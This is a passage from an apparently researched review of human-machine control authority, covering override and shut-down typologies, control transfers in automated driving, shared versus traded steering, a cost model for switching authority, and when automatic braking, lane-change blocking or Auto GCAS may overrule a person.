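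Two of the categories separate matters that the other typologies tend to merge. *Control and coordination* covers how the team allocates authority at run time, such as which party should perform an operation at a given moment. *Team capabilities and authority* covers the fixed limits on that allocation, including the person's ability to override the robot or shut it down. For example, a factory worker and a robot arm might swap tasks all day, but the worker can always use the emergency stop. A typology that recorded only the current division of tasks would leave out the worker's authority to stop the robot.

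The taxonomy does not apply this distinction consistently in its subcategories. It places override and shut-down under safety and risk mitigation, while "authority" includes subcategories on the robot's capabilities and on constraints on the human. Unlike most typologies, the taxonomy covers who may restart a machine after a stop. One requirement allows a robot to resume work after a failure only once somebody has deliberately restarted it from outside the shared workspace. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, list as an open question what happens after someone uses an agent's off-switch.

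Mavridou and colleagues then tested the categories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Only four concerned override or shut-down, and none of those came from emergency response or social robotics. Three concerned starting or restarting a system, and one concerned recovery from failure. The researchers conclude that engineers specify too little about what a team does when normal operation breaks down. The counts support this only loosely, since a single emergency-stop requirement can cover many hazards and they did not try to collect every relevant source. Even so, anyone drafting requirements from documents like these would find few examples to copy.

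The researchers also interviewed five specialists. Some questioned the assumption that control runs mainly from human to robot, and described situations, especially under time pressure or after an error, in which a robot has to guide or temporarily overrule a person. The taxonomy has no subcategory for these situations.

### Which powers each typology covers

The table below compares the typologies by the powers they specify. The first four columns concern what a person may do to the machine. "Block the other party" means the machine can stop the person from doing something, and "change the arrangement" corresponds to change authority. "Partly" means a typology covers the power only in some cases or doesn't settle who holds it. The blocking column is almost empty because nearly all of these typologies assume that a person uses or supervises a machine.

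| Typology | Approve | Veto | Take over | Stop | Block the other party | Change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmler and Frischknecht: automation and autonomy | Yes, automation level 2 | Yes, automation level 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Firlej and Taeihagh: direct and indirect control | Partly, under the usual meaning of "in the loop" | Partly, within "override" | Yes, on the loop | Yes, on the loop | Partly: a system may intervene, but against whom is unclear | No |
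| Vertical and horizontal cooperation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tsamados and colleagues: supervision and teaming | Partly, for actions chosen in advance | No | Yes, by the supervisor | Yes, by the supervisor | No | Partly: teams reassign tasks, but who decides is open |
| Feng and colleagues: user roles | Yes, operator and approver | Partly, by refusing approval | Yes, collaborator; perhaps not from consultant upwards | Yes, observer; a consultant can pause | No | Partly: an approver sets when the agent must ask |
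| Van Diggelen and colleagues: team design patterns | Partly, for moral decisions | Yes, as a ban set in advance | Yes, when a moral issue arises | No | No | Partly: a person or a machine can trigger a handover |
| Mavridou and colleagues: teamwork requirements | Partly, for restarting | No | Yes | Yes | No, though specialists raised it | Yes, within fixed limits |

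## Who may move control from one party to the other?

Most typologies do not settle who holds change authority, the permission to alter how control is shared. Research on transfers of control, most of it about cars, addresses this question directly.

### Four transfers, two of them overrides

Transfers of control differ in who initiates them and who has control afterwards. In *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, Lu and de Winter (2015) use these two differences to sort transfers between driver and car into four types. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the same scheme to people working with AI in general.

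| | The person has control afterwards | The machine has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The person initiates | Human override: a driver brakes, which ends cruise control | Handing over: a driver switches cruise control on |
| The machine initiates | Request: the car reaches a situation it cannot handle and calls on the driver | Machine override: the car takes over from a driver who is having a heart attack |

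The party that initiates the transfer gains control in the two overrides and gives it up in the other two cases. A driver who takes the wheel in response to the car's takeover request has therefore not overridden the car.

Lu and de Winter point out that a party that takes control on its own initiative is usually prepared for it, while a party that is handed control may not be. A driver who hands over to the car has at least been watching the road, but may have been reading when the car hands over to them. The transfer most likely to end in a serious accident may therefore be the car's request that the driver take over, which is not an override.

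The vocabulary for these cases is confusing. Gao and colleagues call the machine's request a "takeover" and the person's handing over a "handover", but others use both words differently. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. They propose that every transfer is both a handover and a takeover, since one party gives up control while the other takes it. Neither word then indicates who started the transfer, so they add "initiator" for the party that requests it and "receiver" for the party that gets the request. Gao and colleagues, however, use "receiver" for the party that gets control.

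With simpler systems such as cruise control, drivers take control back far more often than the car prompts them to, according to *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024). One reason is that these systems often fail to detect when they have left the conditions they were designed for, so the driver has to notice. Drivers also take over to correct how the car is driving, intending to give control back afterward. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) describes a study of real-world driving by Gershon and colleagues, in which drivers often changed the level of automation because the system did not match their expectations or preferences, and not necessarily because of immediate risk.

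Because some of these overrides are necessary and others are optional, a later framework, *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, adds a third question, whether the transfer is required, and arrives at six types. Researchers have mostly studied requests for the driver to take control, especially how fast drivers respond. Gao and colleagues note that human override is widely used but relatively little studied.

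### Ability, authority and responsibility on one scale

No party should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. It is unwise to give people authority over something they cannot do, and unfair to blame them for something they had no authority to control. Ability includes resources such as time, so a skilled driver with one second's notice has very little ability. The worst violation of this rule would be a car that does all the driving while the driver keeps all the responsibility.

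The engineers who proposed the rule also devised a diagram to check it. Its horizontal scale runs from full control by the person at the left end to full control by the machine at the right. The person's bars and arrows are above the scale, and the machine's are below it.

Each party has a long bar that covers the divisions of control it can handle. If a car always needs the driver to do at least a fifth of the work, the machine's bar stops short of the right end. Shorter bars mark the divisions the designers allow. The one in use has a solid outline, and the others have dashed outlines. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means a party may move control in that direction, and a dashed arrow means it may only propose the move. The letter C marks the intended division of control at that moment, and R marks the division of responsibility.

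For example, in HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, both ability bars run the full length of the scale during normal driving. Three short bars represent assisted driving, a middle mode in which adaptive cruise control manages the speed, and highly automated driving. The driver has solid arrows between all three, while the machine has only a dashed one. If a sensor deteriorates, the machine's ability bar shrinks and the highly automated mode becomes unavailable, leaving the driver two modes to choose from.

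In an emergency the driver's ability bar shrinks instead, because nobody could react in time. The machine's arrow becomes solid, and the machine moves control to the fully automated end. The driver still has a solid arrow back, which breaks the rule, since the driver now has authority without ability. The engineers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the system. The requirement survives in at least one important regulation, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which lets the driver override the system at any time, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines.

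The difference between the solid and dashed arrows also matters outside driving. Gao and colleagues distinguish *adaptive* automation, which changes its own level, from *adaptable* automation, which may suggest a change but leaves the choice to the person. Adaptive automation saves the person a decision, but an unexpected change can catch them unprepared. Adaptable automation avoids this but gives the person an extra task, and a distracted person may choose badly. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 summary by Calhoun of experiments comparing the two. The experiments suggest that people tend to prefer adaptable automation and that it can improve performance. It also seems to reduce perceived workload, despite the extra decisions.

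### A handover that needs confirmation

HAVEit ran from January 2008 to July 2011, with 17 partners led by the supplier Continental Automotive, and produced seven demonstration vehicles. Schieben (2012), in *The HAVEit project*, describes its central idea for transfers as a "handshake": one party gives up control only after the other has confirmed that it is taking over. When the car needs the driver, this works as follows:

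1. The system predicts that it will soon reach one of its limits, or detects that the driver is drowsy or distracted. It starts the transfer while it is still able to drive.
2. It alerts the driver with sounds and a visual display.
3. It looks for evidence that the driver has responded, such as hands on the steering wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation. A monitor also checks the driver's attention.
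4. Once it has that evidence, it releases control, and responsibility moves to the driver as well.
5. If the driver does not respond to escalating alarms, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It brings itself to a safe stop and stays there until the driver takes over.

The machine may not stop driving just because it has made the request. If the driver doesn't respond, the machine stays in control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the machine may end the journey, even though the driver never chose that. The design therefore includes a machine override, but in this situation the machine can use it only after asking for help and getting no answer.

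Maggi and colleagues compare what two published standards count as evidence in the third step. In a 2016 SAE document, the automation switches off when the driver's hands are on the wheel or feet are on the pedals. A later ISO standard requires a button press, or steering or braking above a set threshold. The ISO requirement makes a car less likely to hand control to someone who has merely touched the wheel, but meeting either standard doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic ahead.

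The HAVEit researchers tested their transfers in simulators and vehicles. Drivers understood and accepted the requests triggered by drowsiness or distraction. They also understood the ways of taking control themselves with the pedals or steering wheel, though some matched their expectations better than others.

UN Regulation No. 157 now contains a similar procedure. The car must be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to its request, and any built-in screen the driver is using for something else must switch off as soon as the request begins. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these systems as driving in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during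 the minimum risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. This applies the rule about ability and authority, since a car may drive faster only if it can also stop safely without help.

### When the parties have different records of who is in control

Suppose a driver presses the button for automated driving and lets go of the wheel, but the system does not engage because it cannot detect the lane markings. The driver believes the car is steering, while the car's software has recorded that the driver is steering. Nobody is in control, which engineers call a *control deficit*. The opposite mistake produces a *control surplus*, in which the driver believes the automation is off when it is on, and both steer.

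A surplus is mainly a nuisance, and the car can resolve it by leaving more control to the driver. A deficit is worse because the car may crash before anybody notices. The handshake protects against a deficit by making the old controller continue until the new one has confirmed. For the same reason, a display should distinguish a transfer the driver has requested from one that has taken place.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews how such mistakes arise. Drivers can find it hard to tell which of a modern car's subsystems, such as lane keeping and emergency braking, are active. Mistakes are more likely when a system has many modes and when it can change mode by itself. Giving a machine change authority therefore has a drawback even if the machine always chooses the right mode, because the driver may lose track each time it changes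 mode unasked.

The handshake works only if the machine detects that it is about to fail. In a 2008 driving simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues discuss, a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Every participant who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road, while those who had been steering together with it stayed in their lane.

### Taking turns or steering together

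The two groups in that experiment used different forms of control, which Sheridan and Verplank distinguished in their 1978 report. In *traded control*, the person and the machine work on the same task at different times, so one has control while the other waits or supervises. In *shared control*, they work on it at the same time. A driver can use both at once, for instance by sharing the steering with the car while cruise control handles the speed.

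The paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of classroom debates its three authors held over ten years. It concentrates on haptic shared control, in which the car applies a turning force to the steering wheel that the driver can follow or resist. The driver overrides this force by pushing harder, and the automation stays on, whereas an override under traded control usually switches the automation off.

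Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers are responsible for what happens when automation fails. A driver who only supervises loses track of the situation, may lose skill over time, and comes to rely too much on the automation. A driver who can feel through the wheel what the car is about to do stays involved and can correct an error at once. Abbink accepts that traded control works in aviation, but pilots are selected and trained for it and usually have more time to react. He would switch to traded control once a system is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is driving.

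De Winter replies that a driver who stays involved also keeps making mistakes. He finds the benefits of shared control small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The driver and the car can also push against each other, for example when the car starts to change lanes and the driver wants to stay. He considers silent failures just before a curve rare, and he expects engineers to remove their causes by investigating incidents, as they do in aviation.

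De Winter bases his figures on a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Out of 1,000 emergencies, he calculates 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. By his account, traded control would still have the fewest collisions if the automation were right only 75% of the time.

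These figures matter for override because traded control in that study disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not spoil a correct manoeuvre or prevent a wrong one. The comparison therefore supports removing the driver's override during an emergency manoeuvre, which goes further than taking turns. It also depends on reliability figures that de Winter assumed for the sake of argument. Whether a machine should ever have that much authority is a separate question from which form of control produces fewer collisions.

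Petermeijer accuses both of choosing convenient evidence. He cites a test-track study in which an automated car passed uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but had to push against it. Drivers preferred shared control, although either kind could annoy people enough that they stopped using the system. He also notes that little evidence supports Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved.

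Petermeijer hypothesises that the right form of control depends on how complicated the surroundings are. Traded control would suit structured places such as motorways, provided the car can warn the driver well in advance and bring itself to safety. Shared control would suit moderately complicated places where nobody can specify the system's limits in advance. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to do everything. He expects traded control to suit more places as automation improves.

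Events since 2022 have moved partly in that direction. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). However, Peintner, Escher and colleagues, in *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving*, describe a common expectation that cooperative control will work better than takeover requests in most driving situations, but say it remains unclear how such designs would work in real driving.

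### When is a transfer worth its cost?

Even when both parties can take control, the drawbacks of switching may outweigh the benefits. Banik and Hovakimyan (August 2026) calculate this trade-off in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*. Their model covers only traded control and divides a task into short steps. At each step, the human and the machine can each act to move control or stay idle.

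Control passes from the human to the machine only if both act, so the machine can never take control on its own. Control passes from the machine to the human for certain if both act. If the human acts alone, which is an override, control passes with probability *p*, the human's "override propensity".

Let *V*ₕ be the expected cost of the rest of the task, including errors and effort, if the human has control, and let *V*ₐ be the expected cost if the machine has it. The difference *D* = *V*ₐ − *V*ₕ is how much the team saves with the human in control. Acting to move control has a cost of *h* for the human, for instance in attention, and *a* for the machine.

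Suppose the machine has control. An override costs *h* and saves *D* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile once *pD* is at least *h*. If the machine acts too, the team pays *a* as well but removes the remaining chance of failure, which is worth (1 − *p*)*D*. This gives the decision rule:

- If *D* is below *h*/*p*, the machine keeps control.
- If *D* is between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*), the human overrides.
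- If *D* is above *a*/(1 − *p*), both act and control passes to the human for certain.

The middle range exists only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *a*). Banik and Hovakimyan set *h* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.2 in their test, so *p* must exceed 0.6. Suppose a human has a propensity of 0.75, which puts the two thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8, and the rest of the task would cost 10 with the machine in control.

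| Cost if the human had control | Saving *D* | Machine keeps control | Human overrides | Both act | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 0.3 | 10.00 | 10.08 | 10.20 | Machine keeps control |
| 9.4 | 0.6 | 10.00 | 9.85 | 9.90 | Human overrides |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.00 | 9.55 | 9.50 | Both act |

In the first row, the human would do the job better, but not by enough to justify the switch. If the propensity rises to 0.9, the thresholds move to about 0.33 and 2, so an override is best over a much wider range. If it falls to 0.6, both thresholds are 0.5 and the range disappears. A human who has control should hand it to the machine only if the machine would save at least *h* + *a*, which is 0.5 here.

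Below the critical value, the published rule does not match the paper's table of costs. When the propensity is 0.3 and the saving is 0.4, both parties act under the rule, even though the switch has a cost of 0.5, which is more than the saving. Leaving the machine in control would have the lowest cost.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A second control program stood in for the human. It corrected errors quickly but incurred a high penalty, and the researchers fixed its propensity at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the switching rule had an average penalty of 40.5, where lower is better. Leaving the human program in control throughout gave 43.2, and leaving the machine in control gave 45.6. A simpler strategy, which switched to the human program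 whenever the error was large, gave 55.3.

The savings are therefore about 6% and 11%. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results do not support. The rule switched control 1.8 times per run on average, and a real person could hardly change roles twice in three seconds. The simpler strategy's poor result still suggests that a large error alone is not a good reason to call in a person.

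The meaning of *p* is the model's weakest point. In the equations, *p* is the chance that an attempted override takes effect, but the proposed method for estimating it counts how often the person chooses to override. If a pilot tries every time and the switch works half the time, *p* is 0.5 by the first measure and 1 by the second. The design advice is also hard to apply. In the model, an override is worthwhile when the propensity is above the critical value, yet according to the advice, someone who is consistently above it may be intervening too much.

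The model also assumes that both parties have the same goal and that the costs are known. It can then show when a transfer would be beneficial, but its assumptions already determine who may make one. The human may refuse to hand control to the machine, and the machine cannot override the human, so the model cannot represent an automatic emergency brake.

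## When should a machine be able to overrule a person?

An automatic emergency brake takes control from the driver without being asked. This seems to violate a long-standing principle of automation design, that the person should have the final decision. Some engineers argue for exceptions, and their case depends on how often both machines and people are wrong.

### Why people should have the last word

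In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), Inagaki credits David Woods and Charles Billings with the principle that "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation".

In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) argues that the pilot must be in command because the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight. American regulations give the captain of an aircraft almost unlimited authority for the same reason. Billings reasons that to command, pilots must take an active part in the operation, and to do that they must know what the aircraft and its automation are doing. The automation must also behave predictably so that pilots can tell when it has gone wrong. An article in HindSight, a magazine on air traffic safety, applies the same reasoning to air traffic controllers, who are responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

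Billings's other reason is that designers cannot foresee everything. In the late 1980s, an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight, a cargo door failed on a United 747, and part of the fuselage of an Aloha Airlines 737 gave way. Automation can also fail in unexpected ways. Billings argued that people can reason by analogy when nothing in their experience fits, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood situations. Some computers can now reason in a much wider range of situations, but the program that brakes a car still does only one job.

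Billings accepted that pilots make mistakes, and he wanted automated systems to monitor them. He noted that crashes into terrain had fallen sharply since airlines began fitting ground-proximity warnings in 1975. These warnings alert pilots but leave them flying the aircraft, so they are compatible with the principle, which needs an exception only where a warning is not enough.

### Two ways to go wrong at the wheel

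In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use two driving examples to argue that a machine should sometimes be able to overrule a person.

In their first case, the person fails to do something the situation requires. The car ahead brakes hard, and a distracted driver does not respond. In their second case, the person is about to do something unsafe. A driver starts to move into the next lane without noticing a faster car approaching from behind.

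The machine could respond to either mistake by warning the driver or by acting itself. If it acted, it would apply the brakes for the first mistake and resist or block the lane change for the second. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that people sometimes ignore warnings, and that even those who respond need time to understand them.

### Comparing a warning with automatic braking

Inagaki and Sheridan's model of the braking case has two steps. The computer first checks whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes if the driver is not. It can make a mistake at either step, so the notation has to separate the facts from the computer's classification of them:

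- U means that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it really is safe.
- A means that the driver really is taking action, here braking, and NA that the driver is taking no action.
- Quotation marks show the computer's classification. "U" means that the computer classifies the situation as unsafe, rightly or wrongly.
- P(x|y) is the probability of x when y is the case. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises a situation that really is unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises a driver who really is not braking.
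- IA means that the driver initiates the action, so P(IA|warning) is the probability that a driver who gets a warning acts on it.

Suppose the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises both facts and the driver then acts. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two checks are independent of each other, so the probabilities can be multiplied:

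P(accident prevented by warning) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking does not need the driver's response, so the last factor drops out:

P(accident prevented by automatic braking) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

No probability can be greater than 1, so removing one from a product can never lower the result. In this model, automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and the two are equal only if every driver acts on every warning. The model assumes that the brakes always work and that braking, whether by the driver or the system, comes in time to avoid the crash.

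In an example with invented values, the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 98% of drivers who are not braking, and 70% of drivers act on a warning. Out of 100 inattentive drivers heading for a collision, a warning would save about 65 (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.65) and automatic braking would save about 93 (0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93).

### What false alarms do to the argument

Those results cover only the dangerous episodes. Most drivers who are not braking have no reason to brake, and the computer will sometimes brake for them anyway. It does so when it classifies a safe situation as unsafe and correctly detects that the driver is not braking:

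P(wrong automatic braking) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

The first factor, P("U"|S), is the false-alarm rate. Suppose it is 2%, and suppose that of every 10,000 episodes in which the driver is not braking, only one is unsafe. These values are also invented.

| In 10,000 episodes without braking | With a warning | With automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 1 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Wrong interventions, in 9,999 safe episodes | 196 false warnings | 196 unnecessary brakings |

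The 196 comes from 9,999 × 0.02 × 0.98. The computer classifies 98% of safe situations correctly, but safe situations are so much more common than unsafe ones that the automatic brake still acts wrongly about 210 times for each accident it prevents.

A warning system with the same sensors would be wrong just as often, but its mistakes would do less harm. A false warning is annoying, whereas a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, as Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge. In the example, automatic braking prevents 0.28 more accidents than the warning does, but it also brakes unnecessarily 196 times. If even one in 700 of those unnecessary brakings caused an equally serious crash, automatic braking would have no advantage over the warning.

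Automatic action still prevents more of the accidents it targets. But whether the machine should have the authority to act now depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and the harm each false alarm does, and neither is in the formula for prevention. In this example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.01% to get down to one unnecessary braking per accident prevented.

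A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information before it acts. Waiting makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to respond, but an automatic brake needs much less time. The best argument for automatic action may therefore be that the machine can decide later. False alarms also make warnings less effective, since drivers who had heard nearly 200 false warnings for each real danger would probably not keep responding to 70% of warnings.

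### Blocking a lane change

In the lane-change case, the computer makes its checks in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is free. Here, A stands for the lane change.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways a car can act against the driver. Under *hard protection*, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it. Under *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer, and the driver can override the resistance by turning the wheel with more force.

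| The machine's response | What prevents the collision, once the computer has detected the danger | What happens if the lane was free after all |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The driver gives up the lane change on hearing it | The driver may be annoyed, but can change lane |
| Soft protection | The driver gives up the lane change on feeling the resistance | The driver can push harder and change lane |
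| Hard protection | The car blocks the lane change by itself | The driver loses the chance to change lane |

Hard protection prevents a collision with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). For a warning or soft protection, this is multiplied by the probability that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre, so hard protection prevents the most collisions.

When the driver is making a safe lane change, all three responses are wrong with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can make this probability very small. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and a gap in traffic that one driver considers too short may suit another. The choice between hard and soft protection is therefore largely about who bears the consequences when the computer is wrong.

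Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared automatic action with warnings in driving-simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008, which Inagaki and Sheridan summarise. The experiments covered both the braking and lane-change cases, and assessed safety and drivers' acceptance of each kind of help. The simulated computer never made a mistake about the traffic or the driver. For lane changes, the automatic action was hard protection.

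Warnings were less effective than automatic action in both cases because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted the automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, although it was better than the warning at preventing accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

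Their summary does not give the number of drivers or collisions, so it is unclear how large the differences were. The drivers were reluctant even though the computer was always right, so a real car that sometimes blocked a safe lane change would presumably be even less popular. The experiments compared hard protection with a warning, not with soft protection, so they cannot show how many collisions soft protection would let through. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection to hard, even though it may prevent fewer errors. Inagaki and Sheridan favour soft protection as a compromise, because the machine can act without asking and the driver can still take back control.

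### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

Some fighter aircraft already have a machine that takes control without the pilot's permission. A fighter can turn so hard that its pilot passes out, and a conscious pilot may be disoriented or too absorbed in a target to notice the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It entered service on American F-16s in late 2014.

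The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It begins a recovery the moment the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to the U.S. Air Force. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that on the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and gives it back once the aircraft is on a safe path.

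The system has an override function that lets the pilot cancel the recovery, so it is closer to soft than to hard protection. The override does little harm in the cases that matter most, because an unconscious pilot will not use it. But a disoriented pilot might cancel a recovery that was needed.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures, with "at least" 13 pilots, when she announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

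These counts depend partly on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, whose version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In that incident, over Alaska in June 2020, the pilot was concentrating on a display while the aircraft rolled partly upside down and its nose dropped. The system pulled it out of the dive about 2,600 feet above the ground. In one of the disputed incidents, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the alert prompted the pilot to recover without automatic help.

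Even the lower count is good evidence that automatic action can save people whom a warning would not. For an unconscious pilot, P(IA|warning) is zero. The U.S. Air Force reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights with no failures. But a count of saves measures only the benefit of the system. It leaves out how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily in service and how often pilots have cancelled it.

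Ground collision is also an easier problem than traffic. The ground does not move, and the computer has a map of it. An unnecessary climb will usually do less harm than unnecessary braking on a busy motorway, because there is seldom another aircraft close behind. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore stronger evidence for automatic recovery in other fighters than for automatic intervention in cars. The US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

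### When the machine is wrong or takes people by surprise

An override answers the objection that sensors make mistakes only if the person has time to cancel a wrong intervention. Inagaki accepts that this is unrealistic for emergency braking, which is over within a few seconds. If the machine acts fast enough, soft protection may therefore be almost as hard to escape as hard protection. The complaints of French drivers whose cars braked for no apparent reason fit this pattern.

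The model also treats false alarms as independent measurement errors. But a broken sensor can cause the same wrong intervention repeatedly, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. A low average false-alarm rate would do little to help a crew in that situation, which suggests that designers should limit how long and how often a machine can overrule someone on the same evidence.

Even a machine with accurate sensors can be dangerous if the person does not understand what it is doing. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and the autopilot began to raise the nose. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the controls forward, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. The autopilot counteracted the push as if it were a disturbance such as wind. The aircraft stalled and crashed.

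To reduce such surprises, Inagaki adds level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation. At this level, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it immediately. The person has no time to veto the action, so the message can explain it but cannot prevent a mistaken one. This would suit a brief emergency action better than a long struggle like the one at Nagoya, where the pilot knew the autopilot's mode and still could not resolve the conflict.

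### Who answers for what the machine does?

Billings inferred the pilot's authority from the pilot's responsibility. Anyone who gives a machine the authority to overrule the pilot therefore has to explain who is responsible while it does so.

Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is a poor basis for blame. If an emergency leaves a person no time to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold that person responsible just because the rules gave them full authority. This applies the earlier rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Under that rule, the driver should not bear all the blame, but the rule doesn't settle how much the carmaker should bear, even though its engineers decided when the brake would act.

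Another possible answer is when the person has consented in advance. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by pulling up and applying full thrust. They had forgotten that the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, were still extended, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that retracting the speed brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and that hardly any pilot would want speed brakes and full thrust at the same time. He concludes that automation may take such life-saving action without an instruction if the operator has approved it beforehand.

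Fighter pilots can plausibly give this kind of consent, since their squadrons brief them on Auto GCAS. It means much less from someone who buys a car and never reads the manual. The driver behind, who may hit the car if it brakes for no reason, has not consented at all.

Regulators have also worried that drivers will pay less attention if they expect the car to save them. In Japan, this concern led to early emergency brakes that were meant to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on an emergency brake this way. Adaptive cruise control gives a driver time to relax or look for the right exit, but an emergency brake works for only a few seconds, so relying on it offers little benefit and risks the driver's life. Inagaki bases this argument on drivers' incentives, not on observations of their behavior, and concedes that people sometimes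 trust a system without any evidence that it deserves it.

### When the person knows something that the machine does not

Suppose a driver swerves into the next lane to avoid a child while a faster car is approaching from behind in that lane. The sensors detect the faster car but not the child. Hard protection would keep the driver in the original lane and cause a worse accident than the one it prevented. Inagaki and Sheridan's model cannot represent this case because it classifies the lane change as safe or unsafe without considering whether staying in the lane is more dangerous.

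This objection is stronger when the machine blocks a driver's action than when it supplies a missing one. A driver who has started to swerve has made a decision, possibly for a good reason, while one who has not braked may be looking elsewhere, although some will be planning to steer around the obstacle. This difference may explain why drivers in the simulator accepted automatic braking more readily than hard protection.

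Soft protection would let the driver in this example override the machine. It would also let a driver do so who had not seen the other car and was certain that the lane was free. Force on a steering wheel shows how determined a driver is, and a mistaken driver can be as determined as a well-informed one.

Sometimes the machine has information that the person lacks. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that gives crews on converging paths coordinated instructions, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The system only advises, so crews can reject an instruction they are sure is wrong. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as instructed and the other descended despite its system's instruction to climb.

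Neither the person nor the machine has better information in every situation, so Inagaki proposes that authority should move between them as the situation changes. His main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is still below a critical speed, V1, and otherwise continue. Inagaki concludes from a mathematical analysis that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and that the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot may hesitate, unsure whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the circumstances. At low speed, a pilot who notices something the sensors have missed still has time to act on it, but close to V1 even a short hesitation may use up the runway needed to stop.

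## Where does the override sit in real deployments?

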